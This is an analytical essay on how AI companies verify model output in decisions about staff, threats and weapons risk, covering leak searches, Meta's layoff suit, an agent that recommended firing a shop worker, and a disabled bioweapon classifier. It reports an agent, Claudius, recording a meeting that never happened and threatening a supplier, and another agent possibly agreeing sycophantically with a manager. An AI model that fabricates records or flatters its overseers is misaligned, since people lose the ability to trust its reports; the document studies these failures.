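Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that Claude agents still spent 80% of the elapsed time in their sessions waiting for human input. The agents also do a poor job of showing which requests are urgent. An engineer compared them to children who sound as alarmed about opening a juice box as about a bleeding finger.

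Employees have responded with what the study calls "meta-work", such as writing instructions for agents, building dashboards to monitor them and having one agent review another's output. Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of interactive sessions. An automatic classifier produced the 22% figure from a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries, so it is a model's estimate of what people used Claude for. Short and long sessions count equally, so the figure is not a share of employees' time, although Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, describes it that way.

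The study has other weaknesses. Anthropic tripled in size within a year, which makes it harder to tell what AI changed, and it hasn't released the raw data. Researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned Anthropic's motives because it was about to list on the stock market. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an obvious reason to publicise how much work they do but less reason to exaggerate how little of that work its staff can read. Both figures come from the same records, however. Anthropic also uses agents far more than most employers, so its reading hours are a poor guide to an ordinary office today.

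### What a rule that a human checks everything would require

At Anthropic's volume of model output, engineers can't check everything, and finance staff who tried would have no time for other work. The table also overstates how much people can check, because checking usually takes longer than reading. For example, the line in the guards' memo takes a few seconds to read, but confirming the vote requires a phone call. If checking takes three times as long as reading, a finance employee who sets aside a day a week can check about 6% of the output. A company that still requires staff to check everything will probably get approvals from people who haven't read what they approved.

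Wilmers and colleagues compared code that agents wrote for people at Anthropic with code that the same people wrote by hand in the same month and the same part of the codebase. They found no difference in how often the code was later deleted or reversed. Reading less of the code may therefore do little harm, since much of it can be tested automatically. But a company can't run such a test on a claim that an employee leaked a document, and a dismissal is hard to reverse.

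Much of what agents write is probably intermediate work that nobody needs to read. A more practical rule would be to check only the claims that a decision about a person depends on. Suppose a finance employee's 43 hours of text includes ten claims about named colleagues, and each takes 20 minutes to confirm against an outside record. Checking them all would take three hours and 20 minutes, which fits into a working week.

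Somebody still has to find the ten claims. Using another model to find them would save time, but nobody would see the ones it missed. It would be safer to require the check before a decision takes effect. For example, the personnel department could refuse to process a dismissal until a named person has recorded what confirmed each claim in the case. This would also cover claims copied from a chatbot into an email, which a rule about agents wouldn't cover. It wouldn't catch a manager who reads model output that casts suspicion on someone and quietly stops giving them good assignments.

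### Which answers people choose to check

People who can't check everything seem to decide what to check partly by how much they trust the model. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers about 936 real tasks for which they had used AI. All of them used such tools at least weekly, according to Campus Technology's *Study* (2025). For each task, participants reported whether they had thought critically and how much effort it took.

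Workers who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking. Those who were more confident in their own ability to do the task or evaluate the AI's answers reported more. Workers said they checked answers because they wanted good work, wanted to improve their skills or feared consequences such as being fired. Some didn't check because they were unaware of the AI's limits, lacked motivation or couldn't improve on its answer.

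The survey doesn't show that confidence causes people to check less. A worker who asks an AI for a synonym may be confident in the answer and sensibly skip the check because the task is easy. The danger arises when confidence carries over from tasks the model does well to tasks it doesn't. A manager who has seen a model summarise hundreds of contracts correctly may then trust it when it identifies someone as a leaker.

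The reasons for checking also apply less to personnel decisions. Few managers have investigated enough leaks to feel confident in their own judgment, and fear of consequences is a weaker motive when someone else would lose their job over a mistake. This is a guess about how Lee and colleagues' results would extend to personnel decisions, which they didn't study.

### What the surveys leave open

None of these surveys checked whether the advice was correct. A manager could have followed bad advice, never found out, and still reported that the software had improved their decisions.

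Reported checks are also hard to interpret. "I checked it" could mean that someone called the union, reread the memo or asked the model whether it was sure. In a December 2025 study, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its staff. Most said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work to Claude, and they described actively supervising much of the rest. Given the reading hours measured less than a year later, supervision at Anthropic can't now mean reading everything.

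Counting how often managers overrule a model doesn't show what share of its errors they catch. If they overturn 2% of its recommendations, the model may be wrong 2% of the time and the managers may catch every error, or it may be wrong 20% of the time and they may catch one error in ten. A company could distinguish these cases by planting errors in fictional personnel files and counting how many its managers find, much as the trial in Pakistan did with physicians. Outsiders could also inspect the records. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing figures on how well people oversee its agents' actions, and says the company plans to give independent evaluators access to internal systems. That proposal concerns what agents do on the company's computers, so it may not cover a manager who asks a chatbot about an employee.

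Security teams are the hardest to study. They have good reasons not to tell a pollster how they investigate people, and figures for a whole department wouldn't show the habits of a few investigators. Anthropic's study describes private work, in unlogged meetings and direct messages, as "invisible, confusing, and discouraged in an AI-heavy workplace". A leak investigation usually has to be private, so records of Slack activity and calendars would contain little about it. Investigators may check model advice more carefully than other managers because they know how to handle evidence, or less carefully because fewer colleagues see the file and the suspect doesn't yet know there is anything to correct.

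## Personnel and labour decisions at AI companies

Leak investigations are private, but an anonymous source has described how one AI company runs them. AI companies also made decisions about workers in four other recent cases, some of which have better evidence. In two of the five cases, nobody has reported that a model played any part.

| Case | Where the account comes from | Was a model involved? |
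|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's search for leakers | One anonymous source | Yes, according to that source |
| OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers | Public statements from both sides | No report of one |
| Meta's layoffs | A lawsuit and Meta's sworn reply | The workers allege it and Meta denies it |
| Anthropic's strike warning | Press reports and a denial from the union | No report of one; the warning came from a contractor |
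| Andon Labs' dismissal of a shop worker | Mostly the company's own account | Yes, after prompting from staff |

### From a news article to a list of names

In February 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI uses a special version of ChatGPT to look for employees who leak. Its source was one unnamed person familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* retells the report, so the two articles are not independent evidence.

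According to this account, when a news article about OpenAI's internal affairs appears, the security team gives the text to the system, which can search internal documents and employees' Slack messages and email. The system suggests possible sources of the leak by finding files or channels that contain the published information and showing who had access to them.

A security team can check much of this output. If an article mentions a new model's code name and the system returns a Slack channel, anyone on the team can open the channel and see whether the name appears in messages older than the article. The list of people with access can come straight from the permission settings. If the model writes the list instead, it may omit or add names, so the team should compare it with those settings.

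Even a perfect list of the people with permission to open a file can't show who talked to the reporter. Some of them never open it, and most who do never send it to anyone. An access log can narrow the list to those who opened the file, but as with the 40 people in the earlier example, the company would still need other evidence, such as a message to the reporter, to single anyone out.

Comparing access lists can narrow the search for a leaker, but it can point to the wrong people when an article has more than one source. Suppose the article gives a code name, a launch date and a price. The code name appears in a channel with 900 members, the date in a plan that 120 people can open, and the price in a spreadsheet that 60 people can open. Only five people are on all three lists. If one person leaked everything from those files, that person is one of the five. But reporters often combine sources.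 If one employee revealed the date and another the price, both may be outside that group, and the company would be investigating five innocent people.

The search also can't find unrecorded conversations, so an engineer who heard the launch date at lunch won't be on the list for the plan. This makes the list less reliable for clearing people too, although it can still help. If managers suspect someone who had no access to any file with the published details, they need to explain how that person learned them.

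The Decoder says it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone with this method, so nobody outside the company can estimate how often the method's suggestions are right. A count of dismissals wouldn't settle that, since a company can dismiss the wrong person and never find out. OpenAI's engineers had recently presented an internal agent that answers questions using Slack messages and Google Docs. The Decoder guesses that this agent may be what makes the ChatGPT version special and could serve this purpose.

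### The three safety researchers

Eight months after the leak-search report, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) doesn't mention a model or a leak search, so it gives no evidence that the two stories are connected.

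The researchers accuse OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate a break-in by its agents. He said talking to METR was his job. In their letter, the researchers say Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details.

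At least in Korbak's case, the public dispute is over whether OpenAI's policies allowed the way he talked to METR, which he agrees he did. Even a leak search that always identified the sender correctly couldn't answer that. Someone would have to read the policy, the messages and any instructions he had received about working with METR.

### What the Meta workers allege

Meta, which develops its own AI models, announced in April 2026 that it would lay off about 8,000 people, roughly a tenth of its workforce, and notified them in May. On 13 July, 26 current and former employees sued under pseudonyms, alleging that Meta had used AI systems to score, rank and select people for dismissal. All 26 had taken legally protected leave for illness or family, according to ABC News' *26 Meta employees sue* (2026). About half had taken it for caregiving or pregnancy-related reasons.

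*Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026) describes the many signals alleged in the complaint against Meta. They include an assistant called Metamate, which runs on a language model, and "second brain" agents trained on employees' own messages and documents. The complaint also alleges that Meta had productivity scores based on keystrokes, mouse activity, screen content, browser history and email, dashboards showing how many AI tokens each person used, and other AI tools that helped with performance reviews. Meta disputes nearly all of these allegations.

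The complaint calls these systems AI, but a manager would have to check their outputs in different ways. A count of keystrokes or tokens can be accurate and still be a poor guide to someone's work. If Metamate wrote a summary of an employee's year, the summary could also contain false statements. The public accounts of the suit don't establish which kind of output, if any, reached the people who decided whom to dismiss.

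According to the complaint, Meta ran a monitoring programme called the Model Capability Initiative, which captured keystrokes, screens and messages from company devices. The programme could have supplied data for a layoff list, but its existence doesn't show that it did. More than 1,000 employees reportedly signed a petition against it (Tilo, 2026, *Meta sued for AI-driven layoffs targeting employees on protected leave*). Meta reportedly paused the programme after a security incident exposed private conversations and performance data across the company.

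### How leave can look like low output

The workers' main argument holds even if every measurement is accurate. Someone on leave doesn't write code, send messages or use AI tools, so a system that adds up these activities over six months will record less of them for a person who was away for three. Holland & Hart's *When 'Neutral' AI Metrics Aren't*, a law firm's commentary on the case, gives the example of an employee who takes twelve weeks of leave and makes fewer code commits, or saved changes to a program, than a colleague who works straight through.

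With invented figures for three engineers over 26 weeks, the effect on a ranking looks like this:

| Engineer | Weeks worked | Commits | Commits per week worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26 | 260 | 10 |
| B, who took 12 weeks of leave | 14 | 154 | 11 |
| C | 26 | 182 | 7 |

B has the lowest total but the highest weekly rate, so a company that dismissed the engineer with the fewest commits would lose the one who produced the most while at work. Removing the word "leave" from the system's data wouldn't prevent this, because the system can rank B last without any information about B's leave. One plaintiff alleges something very similar about her AI-adoption score. She says it dropped because the system treated her time away as a gap instead of leaving it out of the measurement period.

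Dividing by weeks worked corrects the totals in the table, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. An engineer may spend the last week before leave handing over work and the first week back reading what has changed, and neither produces many commits. A disability can also lower someone's measured output in the weeks they work. And if a manager has already given B a low rating because of the low total, correcting the total afterwards doesn't change the rating.

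### Meta's reply

Linh Doan, a human resources director at Meta, stated in a sworn declaration that people, not AI, made the selection decisions, and that nobody lost their job because of leave or disability. Doan listed the criteria as job level, past performance ratings, tenure, location, job function, specialised skills and the efficiency of reporting structures. Meta also denied using employees' AI usage to identify people for dismissal or to review their performance, according to Wiessner, in *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you…*.

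If the last denial is true, it refutes the allegation about token dashboards. The statement that people made the decisions leaves more room for AI influence, because a manager who made the final choice after reading a model's summary or a software-generated ranking could truthfully say that a person decided. Doan's own list includes past performance ratings. If an AI tool had influenced those ratings, as the complaint alleges, it could have affected who was on the layoff list even if no one consulted a model in May. A director may also not know what each manager typed into Metamate.

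According to Holland & Hart, human review adds little if a manager simply approves a ranking built on flawed data. The résumé-screening experiment is consistent with this, since its participants copied a moderate bias in the recommendations almost exactly.

Some of the complaint's most specific examples, though, are about managers. One allegedly warned an employee that applying for leave "will definitely" lead to dismissal, then refused to put the threat in writing. Another linked an employee's lower rating to "broken time" after an injury. If these allegations are true, they would support the claim of discrimination but weaken the claim that AI caused it, because managers at Meta penalised leave without using a model.

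The 26 cases also can't show that the layoffs fell more heavily on people who took leave. Suppose 5,000 of Meta's roughly 80,000 employees had taken leave. If leave made no difference, a 10% layoff would include about 500 of them, so finding 26 would be easy. If the layoff included 1,000 of them, their layoff rate would be 20%, compared with 9.3% for everyone else. That would be a strong sign of a problem, but it wouldn't show whether software or managers caused it.

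The workers want an independent audit of the selection process. An auditor with the records could recalculate the scores excluding the weeks of leave and see whose ranking changed. The auditor could also compare the scores with the final list. If people with low scores were no more likely to lose their jobs than similar colleagues with high scores, the scores probably had little influence.

### The judge's view of the evidence

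The workers, whose employment agreements require private arbitration, asked Judge William Orrick to stop the layoffs while arbitrators decided their claims. He refused on 17 July, writing that the workers "were not in the rooms where it happened" and had no evidence to rebut Meta's account. Wiessner reports that Orrick considered himself bound to take the company at its word.

That does not amount to a finding that Meta's account is true. Orrick also held that the workers had raised "serious questions going to the merits". He wrote in his order that discovery, the exchange of evidence between the two sides, "will be necessary to test the credibility of Meta's declarants" (Black, 2026, *'Wave of the Future'*). His main reason for refusing was that arbitrators could later award money for most of the harms the workers described, such as lost pay and health insurance.

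Four workers on Meta-sponsored visas were a harder case, because they might have to leave the country if they didn't find new sponsored work within 60 days. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* reports that Orrick ordered Meta to explain how and why it had selected these four. An explanation for named individuals is much easier to check than a general statement about 8,000 layoffs. For example, if Meta said it had chosen someone because of a low rating, one could ask who gave the rating and what they had read first.

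At the latest reported hearing, on 24 August, Orrick said the workers would probably not get a preliminary injunction, a longer-lasting order that would have preserved their jobs during arbitration. The record did not persuade him that they were likely to succeed, according to *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* (Miller, 2026). He thought arbitration suited their claims better, and they can ask for the audit there.

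Meta had argued much the same in a filing two weeks earlier. MLex's *Meta opposes injunction for laid-off employees* (2026) quotes the company's claim that the workers could get every form of relief they wanted in the arbitrations they had already started. That may be right for the 26 workers, but arbitration is confidential. Wiessner quotes Christine Webber, a lawyer who represents workers in other cases, as saying that even a worker who proved that a system discriminated would have "no way of sharing that information with other employees". The public may therefore never find out whether a model influenced these layoffs.

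### A strike warning from a contractor

Anthropic's decision to keep staff home for two days raises similar doubts about evidence, although nobody has reported that a model was involved. The company told employees at its San Francisco offices to stay home on Monday 24 and Tuesday 25 August 2026, reportedly because its security contractor, Allied Universal, had given notice that guards could walk off the job. Maxwell, retelling a Business Insider report, writes that neither company responded to requests for comment. The union said it had neither authorised a strike nor threatened one for that week.

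Allied Universal employed guards and could have heard them talking about a walkout. It had also been negotiating with the union since April, so it had a stake in how its customers saw the dispute. It might have exaggerated the threat to make the union look unreasonable, or passed on a weak rumour because a customer would be angry if a walkout came without warning. No public evidence supports either explanation, but Anthropic would have had good reason to ask what the notice was based on.

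The union also had a stake, and its denial could be truthful even if some guards planned to stay away on their own. By contacting the union, Anthropic would have learned that no official strike was coming, and an official strike is the most likely way for guards to walk out in large numbers. This would not have ruled out an unofficial strike at a single building.

A manager would need to ask the same questions about a model's memo, namely what evidence supports its claim and whether anyone else can confirm it. Giving Allied Universal's notice to a model wouldn't have answered these questions. The model could have written a well-organised assessment that a walkout was likely and cited the notice correctly. A manager who then read both documents might count two sources, though all of the evidence would still have come from the contractor.

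Thousands of guards across California did strike, on Friday 18 September, 25 days after the first day that Anthropic's staff had stayed home. After the vote on 2 September that Jones reported, the union waited until Tuesday 15 September to announce the walkout. KQED lists Allied Universal among the 15 employers in the negotiations.

Whether the warning was right depends on the period it covered, because there was no strike that week but there was one within a month. If Allied Universal had given an 80% chance of a walkout on 24 or 25 August, its Brier score would be 0.64. If it had given an 80% chance of a walkout by the end of September, the score would be 0.04. The reported wording, that guards could potentially walk off the job, gives neither a probability nor a clear deadline, so nobody can score it.

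Judging the risk of a strike well also doesn't help much in predicting its date. Suppose Anthropic had known that guards would hold a one-day strike within 30 days, with every day equally likely. The chance of it falling on one of two particular days would have been 2/30, or about 7%. Allied Universal would have needed evidence about those two days, such as a flyer or several guards asking for the same shift off, to justify a much higher estimate. Months of difficult negotiations made a strike more likely, but they were not evidence that it would happen on a Monday in August.

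Sending people home may still have been sensible. Anthropic generally requires staff to be in the office only a quarter of the time, so two days at home probably caused little disruption. In the earlier example with invented figures, staying home was worthwhile if the chance of a walkout was above 20%, and Anthropic's real threshold could have been much lower. The Wall Street Journal had also reported threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, which would make an unguarded office more dangerous.

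### The shop worker and the forgotten handbook

Andon Labs, a start-up that tests how AI agents run businesses, openly let a model judge a worker as an experiment. It gave Luna, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude, a budget of $100,000 and told it to open a shop in San Francisco and make it profitable. Luna chose the stock, interviewed candidates and hired staff. Andon Labs formally employed the workers and guaranteed their pay, according to Fortune (2026). In summer 2026 Luna recommended dismissing one of them.

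Employment Practices Solutions' *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026), a summary of TIME magazine's report on the trial, says that the worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, or 74%. The count comes from Andon Labs. Unlike a suspicion that someone leaked a file, it is something a manager can confirm from records of shift start and arrival times, without inferring what the worker might do next.

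HRKatha reports that Luna lost track of an attendance policy it had written itself. An agent that works for months accumulates more text than its model can read at once, so its software has to drop or shorten older text, and an instruction can be lost unless something restores it. The staff handbook disappeared from Luna's working memory in this way. While it was missing, Luna told workers not to worry about being late, and they came to see Luna as a lenient manager.

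LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash*, a commentary on TIME's report, says that Luna answered "no worries" to all 27 late arrivals. The dismissed worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, so if both counts cover the same period, other people were late ten times. Luna should then have compared the dismissed worker's record with theirs, although lateness that frequent would be hard to excuse in most shops.

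Luna identified the worker's repeated lateness only after an Andon Labs employee asked it to find and review the handbook. It then recommended a formal warning. The employee replied that the worker had already received several warnings in person. He also told Luna what he had said to the worker, including that at least one thing seemed to go wrong on every shift, and a request to consider whether the job was "really the right fit". Luna then recommended dismissal. Andon Labs called this input a "leading question", asked to see what the model would do.

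It's impossible to tell which part of the input changed the recommendation. The earlier warnings were relevant new information, because a manager might reasonably give one worker a first warning and dismiss another who had already had several. But the employee had also made his opinion fairly clear, and sycophancy could have led Luna to agree with it. Andon Labs could separate the two effects by giving Luna the same attendance records several times, sometimes adding only the warnings and sometimes only the employee's opinion. If the opinion alone changed the recommendation from a warning to dismissal, Luna's recommendation would add little to what the employee already thought.

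Luna also had only one person's word that the warnings had been given. If they were given in conversation, Luna couldn't have looked them up, just as Anthropic couldn't have confirmed a strike by rereading Allied Universal's notice. A dated note signed by the worker would have been better evidence than the employee's claim.

Andon Labs raised the subject of dismissal, supplied the argument for it, reviewed Luna's recommendation and carried it out. The company therefore can't treat the model's recommendation as an independent second opinion. LobsterBlog overstates Luna's role when it calls this the first known case of a language model deciding to dismiss a person.

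Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs' chief executive, doesn't consider the dismissal unethical, and argues that a human manager would have noticed the lateness and dismissed the worker much sooner. The attendance figures make that plausible, but a human manager would probably also have complained after the second or third late shift, when the worker still had time to change. This worker's manager said not to worry, although Andon Labs says a colleague of that manager gave warnings. It is impossible to tell from the attendance records which of them the worker believed.

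## Security and safety decisions at AI companies

Luna's recommendation put one person's job at risk. The stakes are higher when an AI company judges whether a stranger might attack its staff, or whether its models could help someone build a weapon. People can die if the company underestimates the risk, but if it overestimates the risk, it can send police to the home of someone who has done nothing wrong.

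### Anthropic's watch for protests and threats

In September 2026 the magazine The American Prospect published an investigation of Anthropic's security operation. Its reporter, Boguslaw, found an August job listing for an intelligence specialist who would "identify, assess, track, and investigate" global threats. The threats in the listing include activism, alongside terrorism and crime.

Boguslaw also quotes a 2025 podcast in which two of Anthropic's security managers spoke with the head of Samdesk, an outside service that detects risks. One manager, Keon Ellison, recalled an executive's visit to a major city where organisers had planned a protest. The organisers moved it earlier because of a permit problem, and Samdesk gave Anthropic about an hour's notice of the change. Staff chose another route and took the executive into the hotel through a service entrance.

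The reporting doesn't show that Anthropic used Claude to monitor anyone. Despite its headline, Tech Times UK's *Anthropic To Track Anti-AI Activists Before Crime Using 'Predictive' Surveillance* (2026) notes that the alert came from Samdesk, and that there is no evidence that Anthropic investigated individual protesters or can predict who will commit a crime. Anthropic's usage policy forbids customers to use its products for predictive policing.

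The protest alert is a good example of a warning a company can act on quickly. Anyone could have confirmed the new time with the organisers, and the detour harmed none of the protesters. If driving into a hostile crowd does 50 times as much harm as a detour, the detour is worthwhile whenever the chance of meeting such a crowd is above 2%.

Tracking individuals is harder to justify, though Anthropic faces real threats. It told The Wall Street Journal in July that it follows concerning behaviour through a "person-of-interest process" to notice escalation early. According to the Journal, Anthropic was already tracking several of the people involved in incidents later reported to police.

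That overlap doesn't show what share of the people on the list are dangerous. If eight of them were later involved in incidents, that would be one in five on a list of 40 names, but one in 500 on a list of 4,000. The overlap is also partly automatic, because Anthropic itself makes many reports to police and is more likely to report someone it is already watching.

Critics worry that this kind of monitoring treats lawful protest as an early stage of violence. In a second article, Boguslaw reports that private intelligence firms sell assessments of hostility to AI. One of them, Liferaft, analysed thousands of online posts, including some that opposed new data centres, for a report on threats to AI infrastructure and executives. These firms have a commercial reason to find threats. An analyst or a model given a file that groups residents' complaints about a data centre with death threats may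 rate the complaints as more sinister than they are.

Anthropic can get most of the benefit of early warning without listing protesters. Staff need to know a march's time, place and approximate size, but they don't need to know a participant's name unless that person makes a threat.

Someone still has to interpret a threat that a user writes to a model. The San Francisco Standard reported in August that Anthropic had told police about a man who wrote to Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and had Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, "in his sights". The man told the newspaper he had been joking. Anthropic declined to show police the messages, citing its internal policy.

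Reporting him could be reasonable even if he was probably joking, because an attack would do far more harm than a police visit. But officers didn't have the messages, so they had to rely on Anthropic's interpretation. They could look for evidence that he owned a rifle, but they couldn't judge whether the message sounded like a plan or an angry joke.

### The account that OpenAI didn't report

OpenAI decided not to tell police about a user who later carried out a mass shooting. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that, according to police, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026 before killing herself. OpenAI's misuse-detection systems had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025, and the company had banned it.

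In a statement quoted in CJDC-TV's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*, OpenAI credited "automated tools and human investigations" with identifying the account. Particle.news' *OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect’s ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn’t Alert Police* reports that, according to company sources who spoke to The Wall Street Journal, the user had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, and about a dozen employees debated whether to notify law enforcement.

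Some OpenAI staff wanted to contact the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, a law firm critical of OpenAI. OpenAI has confirmed the central facts. It told reporters that staff had considered a referral and judged that the interactions didn't warrant one, as CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports. OpenAI's policy required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" for a referral. The company also said that referring users too often could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced.

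The Royal Canadian Mounted Police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, according to MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

The automated review correctly flagged the account of someone who went on to kill, but staff judged the danger to be below the company's threshold. The word "imminent" may explain part of the error. The shooting came nearly eight months after the chats, so staff could have been right that no attack was imminent in June and still have missed a serious danger. The strike warning had a similar problem, since evidence that something may happen is often poor evidence of when it will happen.

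OpenAI has since changed its position, in practice lowering its threshold for police referrals. After a meeting with Canadian ministers, O'Leary, a company representative, wrote that OpenAI would report the shooter's first account to the police if it found it now. *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals* describes this as part of an overhaul of the company's safety protocols.

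The company also disclosed that the shooter had a second account, so banning the first may not have ended her use of ChatGPT. A ban can make a dangerous user harder to track if later warning signs appear in an account nobody has connected to the first.

### What a lower threshold costs

Lowering the threshold would catch more dangerous people, but it would also send police to many more people who would never have hurt anyone. OpenAI's real figures aren't public, but suppose reviewers see 10,000 accounts a year with violent content, and five belong to people who will attack someone.

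| Rule for telling police | Future attackers referred | Others referred | Share who are future attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only if an attack seems imminent | 1 | 20 | 4.8% |
| If there are serious signs of danger | 4 | 1,000 | 0.4% |
| Every account reviewed | 5 | 9,995 | 0.05% |

The averages in the last column can mislead a company choosing between rules, because the choice depends on who each broader rule adds. Moving from the first rule to the second adds 983 people, of whom three (about 0.3%) are future attackers. Moving from the second to the third adds 8,996 people, of whom only one (about 0.01%) is a future attacker.

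Whether 0.3% is enough to justify a referral depends on the harms. Suppose a shooting does 10,000 times as much harm as an unnecessary police visit, and a visit prevents one attack in ten. A correct referral then does 1,000 times as much good as a mistaken one does harm. The rule for acting given earlier, H/(H + B), sets the threshold at 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. On these figures, the second rule is worth adopting, but referring everyone isn't.

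The result depends on what police do with the reports. If officers receive a thousand reports and can only glance at each one, referrals might prevent only one attack in 50. The threshold then rises to 1/201, or about 0.5%, and the second rule is no longer worthwhile. A company that lowers its threshold therefore needs to know how many reports police can investigate properly. OpenAI's concern about distress is also fair, and a police visit to someone in a mental health crisis could cause much worse harm. But distress alone would have to be very common to outweigh the deaths of eight people.

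Outsiders also can't tell from one shooting how dangerous the account looked in June 2025. If OpenAI had 200 similar accounts, each with a 0.5% chance of leading to an attack, it should have expected one attack even if its staff had estimated every risk correctly. But if the right threshold for referring accounts to police was 0.1%, OpenAI should still have referred all of them. To judge the policy, outsiders would need to know how many accounts staff debated, how many they referred, and what police found.

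Anthropic reported a man who had mentioned its own chief executive, while the victims in Tumbler Ridge were strangers to OpenAI. A company may set a lower threshold for telling police when it would suffer the loss itself. There is no direct evidence that this explains the companies' different decisions, and the rifle message may have been more specific than the chats that OpenAI reviewed. A company could test for such a bias by giving reviewers messages that differ only in their target and comparing how often they recommend telling police.

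### A real article with a false title

In both of those cases, people interpreted a user's words. AI companies also use models to write or edit their own documents, where a small fabrication can be hard to spot. In 2025, Anthropic data scientist Olivia Chen submitted an expert report in the company's defense against music publishers, who had sued over its use of song lyrics to train Claude. *Lawyer admits ‘embarrassing’ mistake after Anthropic’s Claude made up a source* (Dyos, 2025) explains how a false citation got into the report.

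Lawyers at Latham & Watkins, the firm representing Anthropic, found an article that supported Olivia Chen's testimony. Ivana Dukanovic, an associate there, asked Claude to format the citation. Claude returned the correct link, volume, page numbers and year, but the wrong author and title. The firm's manual check missed the error, and the publishers' lawyer accused Chen of citing an article that didn't exist.

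The article existed, so the headline's claim that Claude "made up a source" is a little too strong, but the mistake was still embarrassing. Judge Susan van Keulen refused the publishers' request to question Olivia Chen and said there was "a world of a difference" between a missed citation and an AI hallucination.

Four of the citation's six parts were right, which helps explain how a person could check it and find nothing wrong. Checking one part at random would have given a one-in-three chance of finding an error, and checking two would have given a 60% chance. Only checking at least five would have guaranteed it. The link led to a real and relevant article, so a person who opened it would still have had to compare the title on the page with the title in the citation.

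The lawyers had already found and chosen the source, and formatting also seems too simple to need much checking. The same kind of mistake could happen in a leak investigation. If a manager asks a model to tidy a correct list of the people who opened a file, and the model changes one name, a colleague who only confirms that the access log exists will miss the error. Copying names directly from the log would be safer. Someone who had no part in the mistake can also be blamed for it, as Olivia Chen was.

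### A meeting that never took place

Models can also invent events in records that people might later use as evidence. In Project Vend, an earlier trial with Andon Labs, Anthropic had a Claude agent called Claudius run a small shop in its office. On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" from Andon Labs, but nobody by that name worked there. When an Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another supplier. It later claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the family in *The Simpsons*.

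The next morning Claudius told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic staff objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send many emails to the company's security team. Its notes then recorded a meeting with that team that never happened, in which Claudius was supposedly told that it believed it was a person because of an April Fool's joke. Claudius gave staff this explanation and went back to running the shop.

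Anthropic couldn't fully explain the episode. The date may have prompted some of the odd behaviour, though the conversation with Sarah came a day earlier. The trial used a model from early 2025, and a single episode is weak evidence of how often current models behave similarly.

The Claudius case shows why an agent's notes can't verify the agent's claims. Someone reading the notes a month later would have found a record of a meeting that never happened, with a named department and a plausible reason for it. If another model had summarised the notes, the summary could have included the meeting and cited the notes accurately. The security team could settle the matter by checking its own calendar, which Claudius hadn't written. An agent's note that somebody had warned an employee about handling confidential files would need the same kind of confirmation if the warning were disputed.

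### Eleven months without a safeguard

Anthropic's assessment of its own models contained a more serious error, which doesn't seem to have come from a model. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considered whether its models could help individuals or small groups make known chemical or biological weapons, and rated the models' contribution to catastrophic risk as "very low but not negligible".

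That rating depended heavily on classifiers, programs that monitor a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous answers. In August, a new edition of the report disclosed that the biological weapons classifiers had been off for all traffic on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026.

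*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access without these filters and generated roughly 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, often with screening too weak to stop even the individuals and small groups that this part of the assessment covers. A software flag meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so the traffic never reached anyone who might have reviewed it.

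The August report raised February's rating from "very low" to "low", according to the commentator Zvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*. It separately raised Anthropic's rating for misalignment, the danger that a model itself acts against people's wishes, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason for the misalignment change.

Neither "low" nor "very low" is given a number here, so it is hard to tell how large the correction was. The August report does give ranges for a related threat, in which a well-resourced group develops a new kind of weapon. Zvi lists a 1 to 10% chance that a given group tries, a 1 to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5 to 20% chance per decade that the weapon then causes an attack or accident. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. The overall range that Zvi reports, 1 in 20,000 to 1 in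 50 per decade, would fit about ten such groups. The top of that range is 400 times the bottom, and Zvi argues that even a 2% chance per decade makes this risk very important.

### The assumption behind the February rating

The February report's list of people who could use models without the classifiers included up to 10,000 users at a life sciences company, people with US security clearances who used a government version of Claude, and a few hundred others. It omitted the contractors, who outnumbered the life sciences company's exemptions by about five to one.

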